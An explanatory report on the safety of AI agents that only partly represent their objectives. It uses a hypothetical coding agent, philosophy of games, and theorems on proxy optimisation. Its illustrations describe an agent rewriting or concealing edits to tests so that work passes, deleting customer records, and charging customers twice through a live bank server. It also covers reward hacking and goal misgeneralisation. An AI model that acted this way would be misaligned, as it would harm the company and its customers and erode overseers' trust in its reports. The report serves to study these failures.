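# Can an AI agent safely pursue an objective it only partly represents?

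## What it means to represent an objective only in part

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that receives a goal in ordinary language and takes a series of actions to reach it, such as reading files, running commands, writing code and sending messages. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe the most general of these systems as agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user "in line with the user's expectations". Meeting those expectations is difficult because people leave many of them unstated.

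Economists have long studied this difficulty in cases where one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose understanding or incentives diverge from the principal's. Rudner and Toner (2021) directly compare this problem with machine learning in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Below, "the principal" means the person or organisation an AI agent acts for.

### The payment service

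Suppose a company runs a payment service, software that charges customers' cards and records each charge. After an update, the service fails some of its tests, which are small programs that run the software and check its output. An engineer asks a coding agent to make the service pass its tests. The agent may edit the source code, but it may not edit the tests or touch outside systems such as the bank's servers. Nobody mentions that the old customer records must be preserved, because a human colleague wouldn't need to be told.

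Four steps lead from the company's wishes to what happens on its computers. The company has an *intended objective*, which is everything it wants from the job, including things no one has stated. The engineer turns this into a *specified objective*, which is what the agent is given to pursue. In this case it is an instruction, but it can also be a test, a written document or a reward function (a formula that scores the agent's conduct during training). A specified objective is also called a *proxy* because it stands in for the intended one. The agent then forms a *representation*, which is the information about the goal and limits that it holds in a form it can use to choose an action. The fourth step is the action itself.

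Any one of the links between these steps can fail while the others hold. For example, suppose the tests fail because the oldest records store dates in a format that the new code cannot read. The agent adds a few lines to the source code that delete every record in the old format when the service starts, and all the tests pass. The agent has fully understood its instruction and edited only source code, but the company loses years of records when it puts the new version live. The fault lies between the intended and the specified objective, because the engineer's instruction did not mention keeping the records. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) calls a user's prompt a "lossy projection" of the user's intent. The losses include alternatives that the user considered and rejected without writing the decision down. The company's engineers, for instance, might have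 discussed dropping the old records and decided against it without recording the decision in any file.

Suppose instead that the engineer puts the ban on editing tests in a file of project guidelines, and the agent never opens it. Or the agent opens the file early in a long session, but by the time it needs the rule, the rule has dropped out of its context window, the text a language model can take into account at once. Either way, the agent rewrites the failing test. This time the specification covered the point that mattered, but the agent held only part of the specification. Gabriel and colleagues make a similar distinction between the writer's errors and the reader's when they warn of accidents from "misspecified or misinterpreted instructions".

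In a last variant, the agent has the ban in its context window and repeats it correctly when the engineer asks, but edits the test anyway. It holds the rule but is not guided by it. *Guidance* means that the agent acts as it does because of the goal or rule, and would act differently if the goal or rule were different. Compliance is weaker than guidance. An agent that leaves the tests alone only because it happened to find the bug in the source code first has complied with the ban, but the ban did not affect what it did.

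Rudner and Toner use a shorter chain of three specifications. They distinguish the ideal specification (a robot should move a mug across a room quickly and break nothing), the design specification (a formula that penalises slowness, closeness to other objects and a wrong final position) and the revealed specification, which is what the robot does once in use. These distinctions are enough to show that something went wrong, but they don't separate an agent that never received a rule from one that received it and went ahead anyway. The two need different remedies, because showing the guidelines file to the first agent might well fix the problem, while the second has already read it.

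### The goal and the permissible means

One part of the instruction to the coding agent concerns the outcome the company wants. The other concerns the *permissible means*, the ways of reaching that outcome that the company allows. An agent can know either part well and the other badly.

The deleted records show that a partly known goal can cause harm even when the agent knows and obeys every stated limit. That agent was missing part of the desired end state. In the opposite case, the agent knows the whole goal, including that the records must survive, but hasn't been given the sentence about outside systems. It repairs the date handling properly, and the finished code is exactly what the company wanted. But to make sure that charges go through, it sends a few hundred of them to the bank's live server, and a few hundred customers pay twice.

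One could instead treat deleting the records as a forbidden means of passing the tests. The line between goals and means depends partly on how we choose to classify things. One workable way to draw it is to ask whether the principal would still object if the end state were perfect. If so, the objection is to the means. The company wants its old records to survive however the agent gets the tests to pass, so their survival is part of the goal.

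### Misspecification, gaming and misgeneralisation

*Reward misspecification* is a property of the reward function or instruction that the principal gives the agent. Let *U* be the value that the principal puts on an outcome and *R* the score that the specification gives it. The specification is misspecified if it ranks some outcomes differently from the intended objective, so that *U*(*x*) > *U*(*y*) but *R*(*x*) ≤ *R*(*y*) for some outcomes *x* and *y*. In the payment service, let *x* be one failing test with all records intact and *y* a clean run of tests with the records gone. The company much prefers *x*, but *y* scores higher if only the tests count. Almost any short instruction will misorder some such pair, and there are theorems about how hard this is to avoid.

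*Specification gaming*, by contrast, is behaviour by an agent that satisfies the specified objective in a way that defeats the intended one. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm in training. Its designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up. Krakovna and colleagues remark that it is easy to miss one of these requirements. When the specification is a reward signal, as here, researchers usually call the behaviour *reward hacking*.

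The word "gaming" suggests cunning, but the definition requires none. Rudner and Toner retell the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing litter to its handler. It took to hiding litter in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, one fish at a time. Nor does a misspecification always lead to gaming. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. So the company's instruction might have served for years with agents too clumsy to think of deleting records, and a better agent would then expose a flaw that had been there all along. (Whether rewriting a failing test is gaming depends on what one counts as the specification. It satisfies the demand that the tests pass. It also plainly breaks the ban on touching them.)

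Both ideas place the original fault in the specification, but *goal misgeneralisation* does not. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term for a trained system that competently pursues an unintended goal even though its training feedback was correct. In their main example, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It steered skilfully round the obstacles but incurred repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. The training had not distinguished the goal of following the bot from the intended goal, because following the expert bot also meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

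The definition has two conditions. In the new setting, the system must still be capable of pursuing the intended goal, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do so, and its behaviour must fit a different goal. The first condition excludes systems that break down. For example, when the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, and Shah and colleagues do not count that as pursuing a wrong goal.

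Another of their experiments is more relevant to partial representation. An agent in a grid world gained a point for each apple it ate and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected it but earned no points. When trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, the agent learned to value shields. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting them at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. During training, the agent ate some apples and never received a point for a shield, so it had the information needed to distinguish the intended goal from collecting shields, but it could do well without using that information. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

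A coding agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its developers correctly penalised every lost record across thousands of practice jobs, but the records were always in a folder named "data". The agent might learn only to leave that folder alone, and then delete records that a payment service keeps somewhere else. More varied practice jobs might prevent this, but a better reward function would not, because the original one was already correct. The two problems can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a principal can specify the goal imperfectly and the agent can then generalise badly from the imperfect version.

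### Two senses of "safe"

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, use "safe" in a technical sense. An agent's conduct has *modal safety* if it is right in the actual situation and would also have been right in the situations that could easily have arisen instead. The agent that left the tests alone because it happened to look in the source code first did not have modal safety. If the files had come up in another order, it would have edited a test.

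*Practical safety* is safety in the ordinary sense, meaning that the agent does no serious harm. Harm here means a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment, as defined in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines risk, in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

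An agent that reliably follows a harmful specification is safe in one sense but not the other. Suppose the engineer had written "delete every record in the old format", forgetting that pending refunds depend on those records. A dependable agent would delete them, and would do the same on a different server, with different file names, or with the tests run in any order. The instruction guides the agent, which gets things right by that standard in every nearby situation, but customers still lose their refunds.

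An agent that reliably served the *intended* objective would have stopped to ask about the refunds, so judging reliability by that standard closes most of the gap between reliability and safety. A reliable agent could still cause harm, because the principal may want something harmful. Rudner and Toner make this point about designers who are malicious or merely indifferent, arguing that a close match between what they want and what the system does is necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI. An agent can also be very unreliable without harming anyone, for example if it makes random edits in a sealed-off copy of the payment service.

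### What it means to say that a language model holds a rule

So far this report has said that the coding agent "held" rules and "knew" limits, but a language model may not be able to do either. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes two of the main views. Representationalists look for an internal structure that carries the content of the belief, while dispositionalists define belief by its match with behaviour. Whether a language model can have beliefs at all depends largely on which view one accepts.

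We can describe an agent's objective without settling whether the agent has a mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" for states we ascribe to a system because its behaviour makes sense in those terms, with no claim about whether it has a mind. He admits that even simple systems have such states, including a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this reduces anything we then say about language models to mere description. That may be a fair complaint about the philosophy of mind, but the company that has lost its records needs a description that predicts what the agent will do next, and quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires can provide one. Shah and colleagues likewise define a goal without requiring an internal representation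 or a desire.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a behavioural test for belief: an agent believes something, in the relevant sense, if it acts as though it observes the thing to be true and would act differently if it observed it to be false. To check whether the agent holds the ban on editing tests, the engineer can run the job twice, once with the ban and once with permission to edit tests, and ask the agent each time which files it may change. If its answers change with the rule, the agent holds the rule in a form it can use at least to answer questions. If its edits change with the rule as well, the rule also guides its edits. If only its answers change, the agent holds the rule but the rule doesn't guide its edits, and the engineer can establish this without a theory of belief. If neither changes, the agent's behaviour leaves open what it holds.

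The method has weaknesses. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models' beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals, and that a model may treat an altered description of its situation as a cue to play a role. Changing the rule may therefore also change the model's other beliefs or prompt it to play a role. The evidence that ascribing beliefs to models predicts their behaviour has nonetheless improved. *does chatgpt have a mind?* (2024) found the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models now behave coherently enough for ascribed beliefs to predict their conduct well, which was not reliably true of early models. However, the study covers single decisions, so its result applies only partly to a coding agent,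 which makes a long series of them.

### How much access is enough

An agent does not have to represent all of its goal and permissible means itself. It has *epistemic access* to them if it can find out what they are from what it already holds, from a document or from another party. The document may be a *rulebook*, meaning any written statement of goals and limits that developers train the agent on, that someone gives it or that it can consult. The other party may be a *referee*, a person or system that rules on particular acts before, during or soon after they happen. *Oversight bodies*, such as auditors, evaluators and regulators, set, check or enforce rules across many acts and many agents. Philosophers of games have argued that players, too, can do without knowing all the rules if they have enough of this access.

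The coding agent could have opened the guidelines file or asked the engineer about the old records, but to ask, it would have needed some sign that there was anything to ask about. This raises the question of how much access an agent needs to what its principal wants and to the means its principal allows. The access must be enough for these to guide the agent to act acceptably, and without serious harm, both in the case at hand and in cases that could easily have come up instead.

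## How much a player must know about the rules and the goal

Philosophers of games ask how much of a game's rules and goal a person must know to play it, which is a smaller version of this report's question. Games make a convenient test case because most have written rules and people largely agree about who is playing. The discussion starts from a definition by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who rejected Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that nobody can define games.

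### Suits's definition

Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, begins by contrasting games with work. A rational worker looks for the most efficient way to reach a goal, but a golfer does not. Someone who only wanted a small ball in a hole would drop it in by hand rather than hit it with a stick from several hundred yards away. Similarly, a runner goes round the track, even though cutting across the infield would be a faster way to the finish line.

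In his later book *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits gave names to the four parts of his definition, which Wolf-Root (2018), in *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game*, quotes in full. In golf they come out as follows:

- The *prelusory goal* is the state of affairs that the player tries to bring about, here a ball in a hole. ("Lusory" comes from the Latin for game, and the goal is prelusory because one can describe it without mentioning the rules of golf.)
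- The *lusory means* are the ways of getting there that the rules permit, here strokes with a club.
- The *constitutive rules* prohibit more efficient means, such as carrying the ball, in favour of less efficient ones.
- The *lusory attitude* is the player's acceptance of these rules just because they make golf possible.

Suits considers an objection to the idea that games are inefficient. The objection is that a golfer aims to sink the ball with a club in as few strokes as possible, and a club is not inefficient for that purpose, since nothing else would do. Suits replies that golf is inefficient only as a way of getting the ball into the hole, which is one of three ends a player has at once. She also wants to win, by getting the ball there within the rules, and to play, which means to be engaged in trying to win.

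The prelusory goal and the lusory means correspond roughly to the coding agent's goal and permissible means. The definition specifies what a player must attempt, what means she must use and what she must accept, but not what she must know.

### Accepting rules one cannot identify

Schwengerer (2018), in *An Epistemic Condition for Playing a Game*, argues that this omission leaves the definition incomplete. He starts from the fact that a person can pick out the same goal in different ways. A sprinter might aim to cross the specific finish line in front of her, or to cross a line on the track after running 100 metres. Both aims may concern the same line. Schwengerer compares this to Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, and its sense, roughly how it presents that thing.

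The sprinter can work out what to do from her description, but not every description is enough for that. A person could aim at "whatever goal the others have" and accept "whatever rules the others accept". If the others are playing golf, these phrases refer to the goal and rules of golf, even if the person has never heard of the game.

Suppose Mara, who knows nothing about golf, sees four people crossing a field with bags of clubs and wants to join in. She resolves to pursue whatever goal they are pursuing, under whatever rules they accept, because that will let her take part in their activity. They lend her a club and a ball. She thinks the outing is some kind of ceremonial walk and hits the ball now and then because they do. Once, it happens to roll into a hole. She had adopted the golfers' goal, which was to get the ball into the hole, and she used only a club. The rules she accepted prohibit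 easier methods, and she accepted them for the right reason. Mara therefore seems to meet all of Suits's conditions, but she was not playing golf, because she had no idea that the hole mattered.

Schwengerer concludes from cases with this structure that Suits's conditions are not jointly sufficient, and that playing a game also requires an epistemic condition about the player's access to the goal and rules. He adds that the problem also affects accounts of playing that rely on commitment. Mara could promise the others aloud to follow whatever rules they follow and still be no closer to playing golf.

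A defender of Suits might reply that Mara never *attempted* to get the ball into the hole, because attempting something requires knowing enough about what would count as success to take a step towards it. This is plausible, but it concedes most of what Schwengerer argues for. If attempting a goal requires some knowledge of it, then the definition already contained an epistemic condition, and someone still has to say how much knowledge is required.

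### Between full knowledge and luck

Requiring players to know the goal and every rule would leave very few players. A chess beginner who has never heard of *en passant*, an unusual pawn capture, is still playing chess. Reiland (2022) points out in *Squid games and the lusory attitude* that many games have rules so complicated that only the officials grasp them. Some games also deliberately hide information from players. In the board game Ankh-Morpork, each player has a secret victory condition that the others must work out, according to *How victory conditions frame play* (Pearce, 2022).

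At the other extreme, requiring only that a player's behaviour fit the rules is too weak, because Mara's behaviour fit them by luck. Epistemologists have found the same problem with belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In a well-known example from Roderick Chisholm, a man sees what looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but there is a sheep elsewhere in the field, out of his sight. His belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he doesn't know that there is a sheep in the field.

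A common explanation of why the man in Chisholm's case lacks knowledge is that he could too easily have been wrong. Duncan Pritchard builds a theory of knowledge around excluding this kind of luck, and *Anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard, 2007) gives an overview of it. On safety-based theories, a person knows something only if her belief is true and would also be true in nearly all the nearby situations in which she formed it in the same way. In Chisholm's case, the real sheep could easily have been in the next field, and the man would still have believed there was one in this field.

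Schwengerer applies the idea to behavior. A player needs enough epistemic access for the goal and the permissible means to "guide one's behavior safely enough", but she doesn't need to know every goal and means personally. This requires both guidance and modal safety, and a person can have either without the other.

Suppose Mara, a golfer with a bad back, never bends down to pick up her ball. Her conduct is modally safe with respect to the rule against carrying it, because she obeys that rule in every nearby situation. But the rule does not guide her, since she obeys it only because of her back and would play the same way if carrying were allowed. Schwengerer notes that A. J. Kreider hinted at this in 2011, when he required players to act "from the rules and not merely in accordance with them". He adds that Kreider did not develop the point, and did not see that a person can, like Mara, have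 the right lusory attitude and still fail to act from the rules.

The other combination is harder to judge. Suppose a shop sells a rulebook for a card game, and half the copies have a misprint that reverses an important rule. Ben happens to buy a good copy, studies it and follows it. The rules guide him, but he could easily have bought a bad copy and played wrongly. If that counts as a nearby situation, his conduct is not modally safe, yet it would be strange to deny that he is playing the game. We can save the safety condition by considering only situations in which Ben learns the rules the same way, by reading this copy, since he gets them right in all the nearby ones. Epistemologists similarly distinguish luck in getting good evidence, which most of them tolerate, from luck in being right once one has it. But whether Ben's conduct is safe then depends on what counts as learning the rules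 the same way, and defenders of safety-based theories have never found an easy rule for that.

The word "enough" also leaves the threshold unspecified. A golfer who misapplies an obscure rule once in fifty rounds is playing golf, while someone who misapplies the main rules on every hole probably isn't. There doesn't have to be an exact point between these cases where playing begins, and for games the lack of one hardly matters.

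### Access through books and other people

Since players need access to the rules and the goal rather than knowledge of them in their own heads, Schwengerer suggests that tools such as rulebooks, and people such as referees, might supply part of that access. He relates this "extended representation" to an example in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others. Schwengerer stresses that the notebook's contents *guide* Otto, which is an important part of the case for calling them beliefs.

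A rulebook can work in the same way. A golfer whose ball has stopped against a fence may not know what the rules allow, but she can look up the relevant passage and follow it. An 800-metre runner who doesn't know when she may leave her lane can ask an official. In both cases the rule guides the player through something outside her head. One can accept this without accepting that Otto's notebook contains beliefs, because the condition requires only that the player have access to the rules.

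Written rules make this possible on a large scale. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen observes that structured games let people "design, record, and transmit forms of activity". Strangers on different continents can play the same game because each group can consult the same written rules. But those rules don't help a golfer who never reads them.

Mara was walking beside four people who knew the rules and would gladly have answered her questions. If having such people within earshot is enough for epistemic access, she had it all along and was playing golf after all. Schwengerer's condition, that the goal and means *can* guide the player, does not obviously exclude this result. A natural repair to the condition is to ask what the person would do. Otto opens his notebook whenever he needs an address, but Mara would hardly ever have asked about the hole, because it had not occurred to her that there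 was anything to ask. On this reading, a book or a companion adds to a player's access only to the extent that she would use it when it mattered, or that the companion would step in without being asked, as a referee does.

### Copying, late rules and the wrong game

Schwengerer considers a young child who imitates older children at play. The child may accept whatever goal and rules they accept, and its behaviour may fit the game, but he thinks we would be reluctant to say that it is literally playing rather than mimicking the others or pretending. An obvious explanation is that the child follows the older children's movements rather than the rules. If one of them cheats, the child will copy that too. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent had the same weakness, since it copied the bot's mistakes.

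But suppose that the older children never break a rule and never leave. Then copying them keeps the child within the rules in every nearby situation. If the rules were different, the older children would move differently, and so would the child. The child now seems to have both guidance and safety. In most games, imitation would still fail eventually, because players' roles differ. A child who is "it" in tag has nobody to copy. But in a game where everyone runs on one signal and freezes on another, imitation could last for the whole game. I am not sure any sharp line separates a perfect mimic from a player.

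Schwengerer's view that playing requires know-how helps somewhat, because a child who knew how to play could continue after the others went home. He limits this claim to games and leaves open whether other performances require know-how, mentioning John Bengson and Marc Moffett's example of a figure skater who supposedly can perform a jump without knowing how.

Games whose rules emerge during play, on the other hand, give us a reason not to require too much knowledge. Schwengerer mentions "legacy" games such as *Risk Legacy*, by Rob Daviau and Chris Dupuis, in which players open sealed packets over several sessions and find new rules inside. At the first session, no player knows all the rules, and no referee does either, but they are certainly playing. They don't yet need the information they lack, because they get each new rule from the box before anyone has to act on it, and they know when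 to open the packets. Mara, by contrast, lacked information she needed for her next stroke.

A player can also know the rules of a game very well when the others are not playing that game. Herzog, in *The Game You Are In*, discusses people who think they are taking part in a shared practice when the other party does not comply with its spirit. To invent an example, a newcomer to a friendly poker evening may know the rules perfectly but not know that the other three players are sharing their winnings, and studying the rules further won't help her.

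A reviewer suggested to Schwengerer that Suits's definition might give the right results if it said that a player must *intentionally* use only permitted means. Schwengerer's answer depends on what "intentionally" means. If acting intentionally is just carrying out an earlier intention, the added word changes nothing, because Mara intended to follow the rules in whatever form she had them, and she did. Elizabeth Anscombe held a more demanding view, that a person who does something intentionally knows what she is doing under the description under which she intended it. This view excludes Mara, who intended to use only permitted means but could not have said at any point whether she was doing so. Schwengerer accepts this, but replies that the epistemic condition would then be implicit in the word "intentionally". That seems right, so the definition would still need the condition.

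### Who puts the rules in force

Suits requires the players themselves to accept the rules. Reiland rejects this requirement, using the Netflix series *Squid Game*, in which people in debt play children's games and guards shoot the losers. He argues that the participants are playing these games, even though they accept the rules on pain of death and not in order to make play possible. His revised definition requires someone to put the rules in force for the players so that they can play, but this can be someone other than the players, such as the Frontman who runs the games in the series. A teacher does the same in a closed-book exam, which Reiland regards as a forced game. Its goal is correct answers, and its rules forbid the efficient method of looking them up.

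This also changes who needs to understand the rules. Reiland thinks that putting a rule in force requires at least some understanding of what it says. If every player had to do this for herself, a player without that understanding could not play. Once the officials can do it for everyone, only they need to understand the rules fully. This explains how a rule can apply to someone who barely understands it. For what players themselves must know, Reiland refers readers to Schwengerer, who complements this account by explaining what more such a person needs before she is playing. The other golfers may well have put the rules of golf in force for Mara, but she still didn't know about the hole.

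Reiland's discussion of speed limits shows that a rule can bind people who cannot be guided by it. A traffic authority puts the limit in force for drivers whether or not they accept it, so a driver who speeds after missing the sign is still breaking the limit.

Philosophers of language have a parallel dispute about assertion. Timothy Williamson proposed that a single rule, to assert only what one knows, constitutes the activity of asserting, much as rules constitute a game. Ishani Maitra objected that speakers follow no such rule, and *Playing Games, Following Rules, and Linguistic Activity* defends Williamson by rejecting the account of rule-following that her objection needs. Other critics have proposed necessary conditions for engaging in a rule-governed activity, and argued that people make assertions without meeting them. Felix Bräuer replies with a counterexample to those conditions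 and suggests a different condition. Philosophers therefore still disagree, about assertion as well as games, over how closely a rule must connect with someone's behaviour before she counts as engaged in the activity.

### Whether a cheat is still playing

Unlike Mara, who wanted to follow the rules but did not know them, a cheat usually knows them well. Suits held that a cheat is not playing at all. A poker player who hits an opponent over the head and takes his money hasn't won, because winning means getting the money by means the rules permit. A player who decides to cheat has replaced the goal of winning with the goal of gaining money.

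This leads to a puzzle that Michael Ridge calls the paradox of cheating. As Wolf-Root presents it, the following four claims are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. Anyone who plays a game at a given time follows its rules at that time.
2. Anyone who cheats at a game at a given time violates its rules at that time.
3. Anyone who cheats at a game at a given time is playing it at that time.
4. Cheating is possible.

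Wolf-Root gives up the third claim. He says a golfer who nudges her ball a millimetre towards the hole with her foot is not playing golf at that moment, although she may be playing just before and just after. A single foul therefore doesn't cancel the whole round. He also exempts *regulative* rules, such as the offside rule in football, which players can be penalised for breaking while still playing the game.

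Ridge's counterexample is a chess player whose first two moves are both illegal. Under the tournament rules Ridge describes, this player loses the game and his rating falls, which wouldn't happen if he had defaulted. Since nobody can lose a game he never played, Ridge concludes that the man was playing. Wolf-Root answers with a sprinter who never turns up for a semi-final. She also "loses" for the purpose of choosing the finalists, even though she didn't run. I think this shows only that the fall in the chess player's rating doesn't prove he was playing, so he may still have been.

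Reiland gives up the first claim instead. He holds that playing a game requires the rules to be in force for the player, who can still break them. This accounts for deliberate fouls in basketball without a separate class of rules. It also explains why cheating is an offence, since a person can cheat only at a game whose rules apply to him.

Whichever claim one rejects, the cheat shows that access is not enough for good conduct. *The True Nature of Cheating* (2008) finds the potential for cheating wherever rules govern a contest and the participants are "expected to know and understand" them. A skilled card cheat may understand the rules better than anyone else at the table. His conduct even depends on them, since he hides an ace up his sleeve only because they forbid it. So a rule guides an agent only if changing the rule would change the agent's behaviour in the direction of compliance.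 An agent that edits a test and conceals the edit because it knows about the ban is responding to the ban, but is not guided by it in this sense.

### From players to AI agents

Someone can meet Schwengerer's condition for playing a game and still do harm, as one of Suits's examples shows. During a motor race, a child crawls onto the track in front of a car. The driver can avoid the child only by leaving the track, which would disqualify him. He runs the child over because no rule ranks higher for him than the rules of racing. Suits insists that this man is playing the game, and more whole-heartedly than most. The driver knows the goal and the rules, they guide him, and he would have kept to them in any nearby situation, so his conduct is as modally safe as one could ask of a player.

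Several parts of the argument apply to AI agents. Suppose the payment company tells its coding agent to "do whatever the company wants". These words describe the intended objective perfectly, including the survival of the old records. But if the agent can't find out what the company wants, it is in Mara's position. It can adopt the right goal under that description without knowing that the records matter. The point about books and people also applies, since the guidelines file and the engineer add to the agent's access only if it would consult them at the right moments. And the company, like Reiland's Frontman, can impose rules on an agent that did not choose them and doesn't fully understand them. The agent's violations then still count as breaking the rules, but that is little help if it had no access to them.

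The most important difference concerns gaps in the rules. Leaving aside the unwritten ethos that develops around many games, any chess move that the rules don't forbid is legal, because there is no chess beyond the rules for a player to violate. Suits writes that following a moral rule makes an action right, whereas following a rule in a game "makes the action". The coding agent's rules are closer to moral rules. The company made them to protect things it cares about, but it forgot to protect other things it also cares about. When the agent deletes the old records, it cannot defend itself by saying that its instructions allowed it. So an agent needs access to the intended objective, which even a complete and perfectly understood copy of the specified objective may not provide.

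Suits's labyrinth example shows a related difference. Suppose someone wants to get out of a paper-walled labyrinth without damaging the walls. If a friend offers her a lift in a helicopter, she should accept, because it would get her out and leave the walls intact. Someone who is playing at getting out of the labyrinth has to decline, because her purpose is to get out through its passages. The company's agent is like the first person, because the company wants its software repaired as efficiently as possible and would welcome a harmless shortcut. The agent must therefore keep judging whether a new method is harmless or would do damage that nobody thought to prohibit, whereas the rules of a game spare players most of that judgement.

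Practical safety also requires a different threshold from playing. Whether someone is playing depends roughly on how likely they are to break a rule or miss the goal across nearby situations. Practical safety depends on expected harm, which is the harm the agent does in each of those situations, weighted by how probable the situation is. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent breaks a formatting rule in one job out of ten, at a cost of £5 each time. Another agent's only mistake is to delete customer records in one job out of a thousand, at a cost of £500,000 each time. The second agent is a hundred times more reliable by the standard for players, but its expected harm is £500 per job, against 50p for the first.

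Harm to outsiders has to count. The child on the race track was not racing, and the customers the coding agent charges twice never gave it any instructions. The agent's access to the principal's wishes protects such people only if the principal cares about them.

Finally, we have to decide again which situations count as nearby. Ben, with his good copy of the rulebook, was playing even though he could easily have bought a misprint. A company that runs its agent on thousands of jobs can't ignore that kind of luck, because on some of those jobs the agent will receive the outdated guidelines file. An agent's pursuit of its goal can also make gaps in its knowledge more likely to cause trouble. A golfer who doesn't know an obscure rule will run into it now and then by chance, but a coding agent's search for the quickest way to pass the tests can lead it straight to whatever the company forgot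 to forbid.

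## What optimisation does to the part left out

An agent that searches for a high score finds the gaps in its instructions and also takes resources from anything the score leaves out, whenever it can use them to raise the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this mathematically and proves when the result is bad for the principal.

### Four attributes and one budget

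In the model, the principal cares about *L* attributes and always prefers more of each. Limited resources rule out some combinations, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The principal gives the agent a proxy that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The agent then changes the world step by step towards the highest proxy score that the resources allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the sequence of changes or the agent's algorithm.

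The example is a service that ranks posts or videos for its users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. True utility is the sum of all four attributes. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more of this budget than the one before.

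Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the service starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with the attributes in the order above. It earns little, but its content is varied and its community is thriving. The squares add up to 100, so the whole budget is in use, and utility is 16. To raise revenue and engagement, the agent has to lower diversity and well-being. At first this increases utility, because a small amount of the budget adds seven times as much to revenue as it would to well-being. Utility rises until the service reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where it is 20, the most that the budget allows.

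The designers would want the agent to stop there, but the proxy score is only 10 and could still rise to 14.1, so the agent continues. At (7, 7, 1, 1), utility is back to 16. The agent finishes at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a utility of 14.1. (These figures assume that it moves the two attributes in each pair together.) The stretch from (7, 7, 1, 1) to the end raises the proxy score by only 0.14 and lowers diversity and well-being by a combined two points, about fourteen points lost for each one gained. An engineer who watched only the proxy would see a tiny improvement over this stretch, even though it leaves the service with less utility than it had at the start.

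### Why the omitted attributes fall to their floors

The two omitted attributes ended at 0 for a reason that doesn't depend on the particular numbers. According to the paper's Theorem 1, if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. This holds for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes.

Suppose the agent settled on a state in which well-being was slightly above its floor. The agent could lower well-being a little and use the freed budget to increase ad revenue. The proxy score would rise, because the proxy includes revenue and omits well-being. So the original state did not have the highest possible score, and the agent would not have settled there. The same reasoning applies to any other omitted attribute.

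The argument holds even if the agent has no malice and makes no mistake. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it also holds if the principal doesn't value what the proxy includes. Suppose a company cares only about whether payments work, and counts passing tests because the two usually go together. They do so only while nobody is trying hard to raise the count. If the same effort can go into either, an agent that maximises the count will put no effort into making payments work.

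When an attribute falls to its floor, gains in other attributes may outweigh the loss, so Theorem 1 doesn't show that the principal ends up worse off. For example, suppose one unit of *x* always trades for one unit of *y*, and the principal values *y* twice as much as *x*. Optimising a proxy that includes only *y* drives *x* to its floor, and the principal gains at every step.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which this cannot go on. The first condition concerns the set of states that the available resources allow and that are at least as good as some level of utility *u*, ignoring the floors. This set must be *compact* for every *u*, however low, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend infinitely in any direction. Loosely, someone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach states that are either beyond the available resources or worse than *u*.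 The second condition is that the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough. If both hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to *u* or below. The theorem also proves the converse, so without compactness this isn't guaranteed for every incomplete proxy.

The main step of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. The feasible states that are at least as good as *u* form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. If the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough, the agent can beat that score by lowering the attribute further and using the freed resources to raise an included one. The feasible states with the highest scores therefore lie outside the set, so they are worse than *u*.

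Compactness tends to hold when returns diminish, meaning that each extra unit of the budget spent on an attribute adds less utility the more of that attribute there already is. Many real goods have diminishing returns, which makes the theorem look alarmingly general.

### Starting points and floors

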